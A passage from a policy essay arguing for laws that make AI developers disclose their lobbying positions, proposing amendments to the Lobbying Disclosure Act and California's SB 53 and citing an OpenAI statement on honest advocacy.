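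Only legislation would bind a developer that refuses to adopt the standard. Congress could start by amending the Lobbying Disclosure Act to make companies report which side they took and what changes they requested on the quarterly form, which already has space for bill numbers. California could add a similar disclosure to the documents that SB 53 requires developers to publish. Quarterly reports would come too late for fast-moving bills, so a state law would need shorter deadlines while the legislature is in session.

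Developers would probably lobby on such a bill too. In June, OpenAI said that groups advocating on AI should "be clear about their policy views" and honest about whom they represent. OpenAI could still object to a particular deadline or penalty, but opposing the whole bill would be hard to reconcile with that statement.
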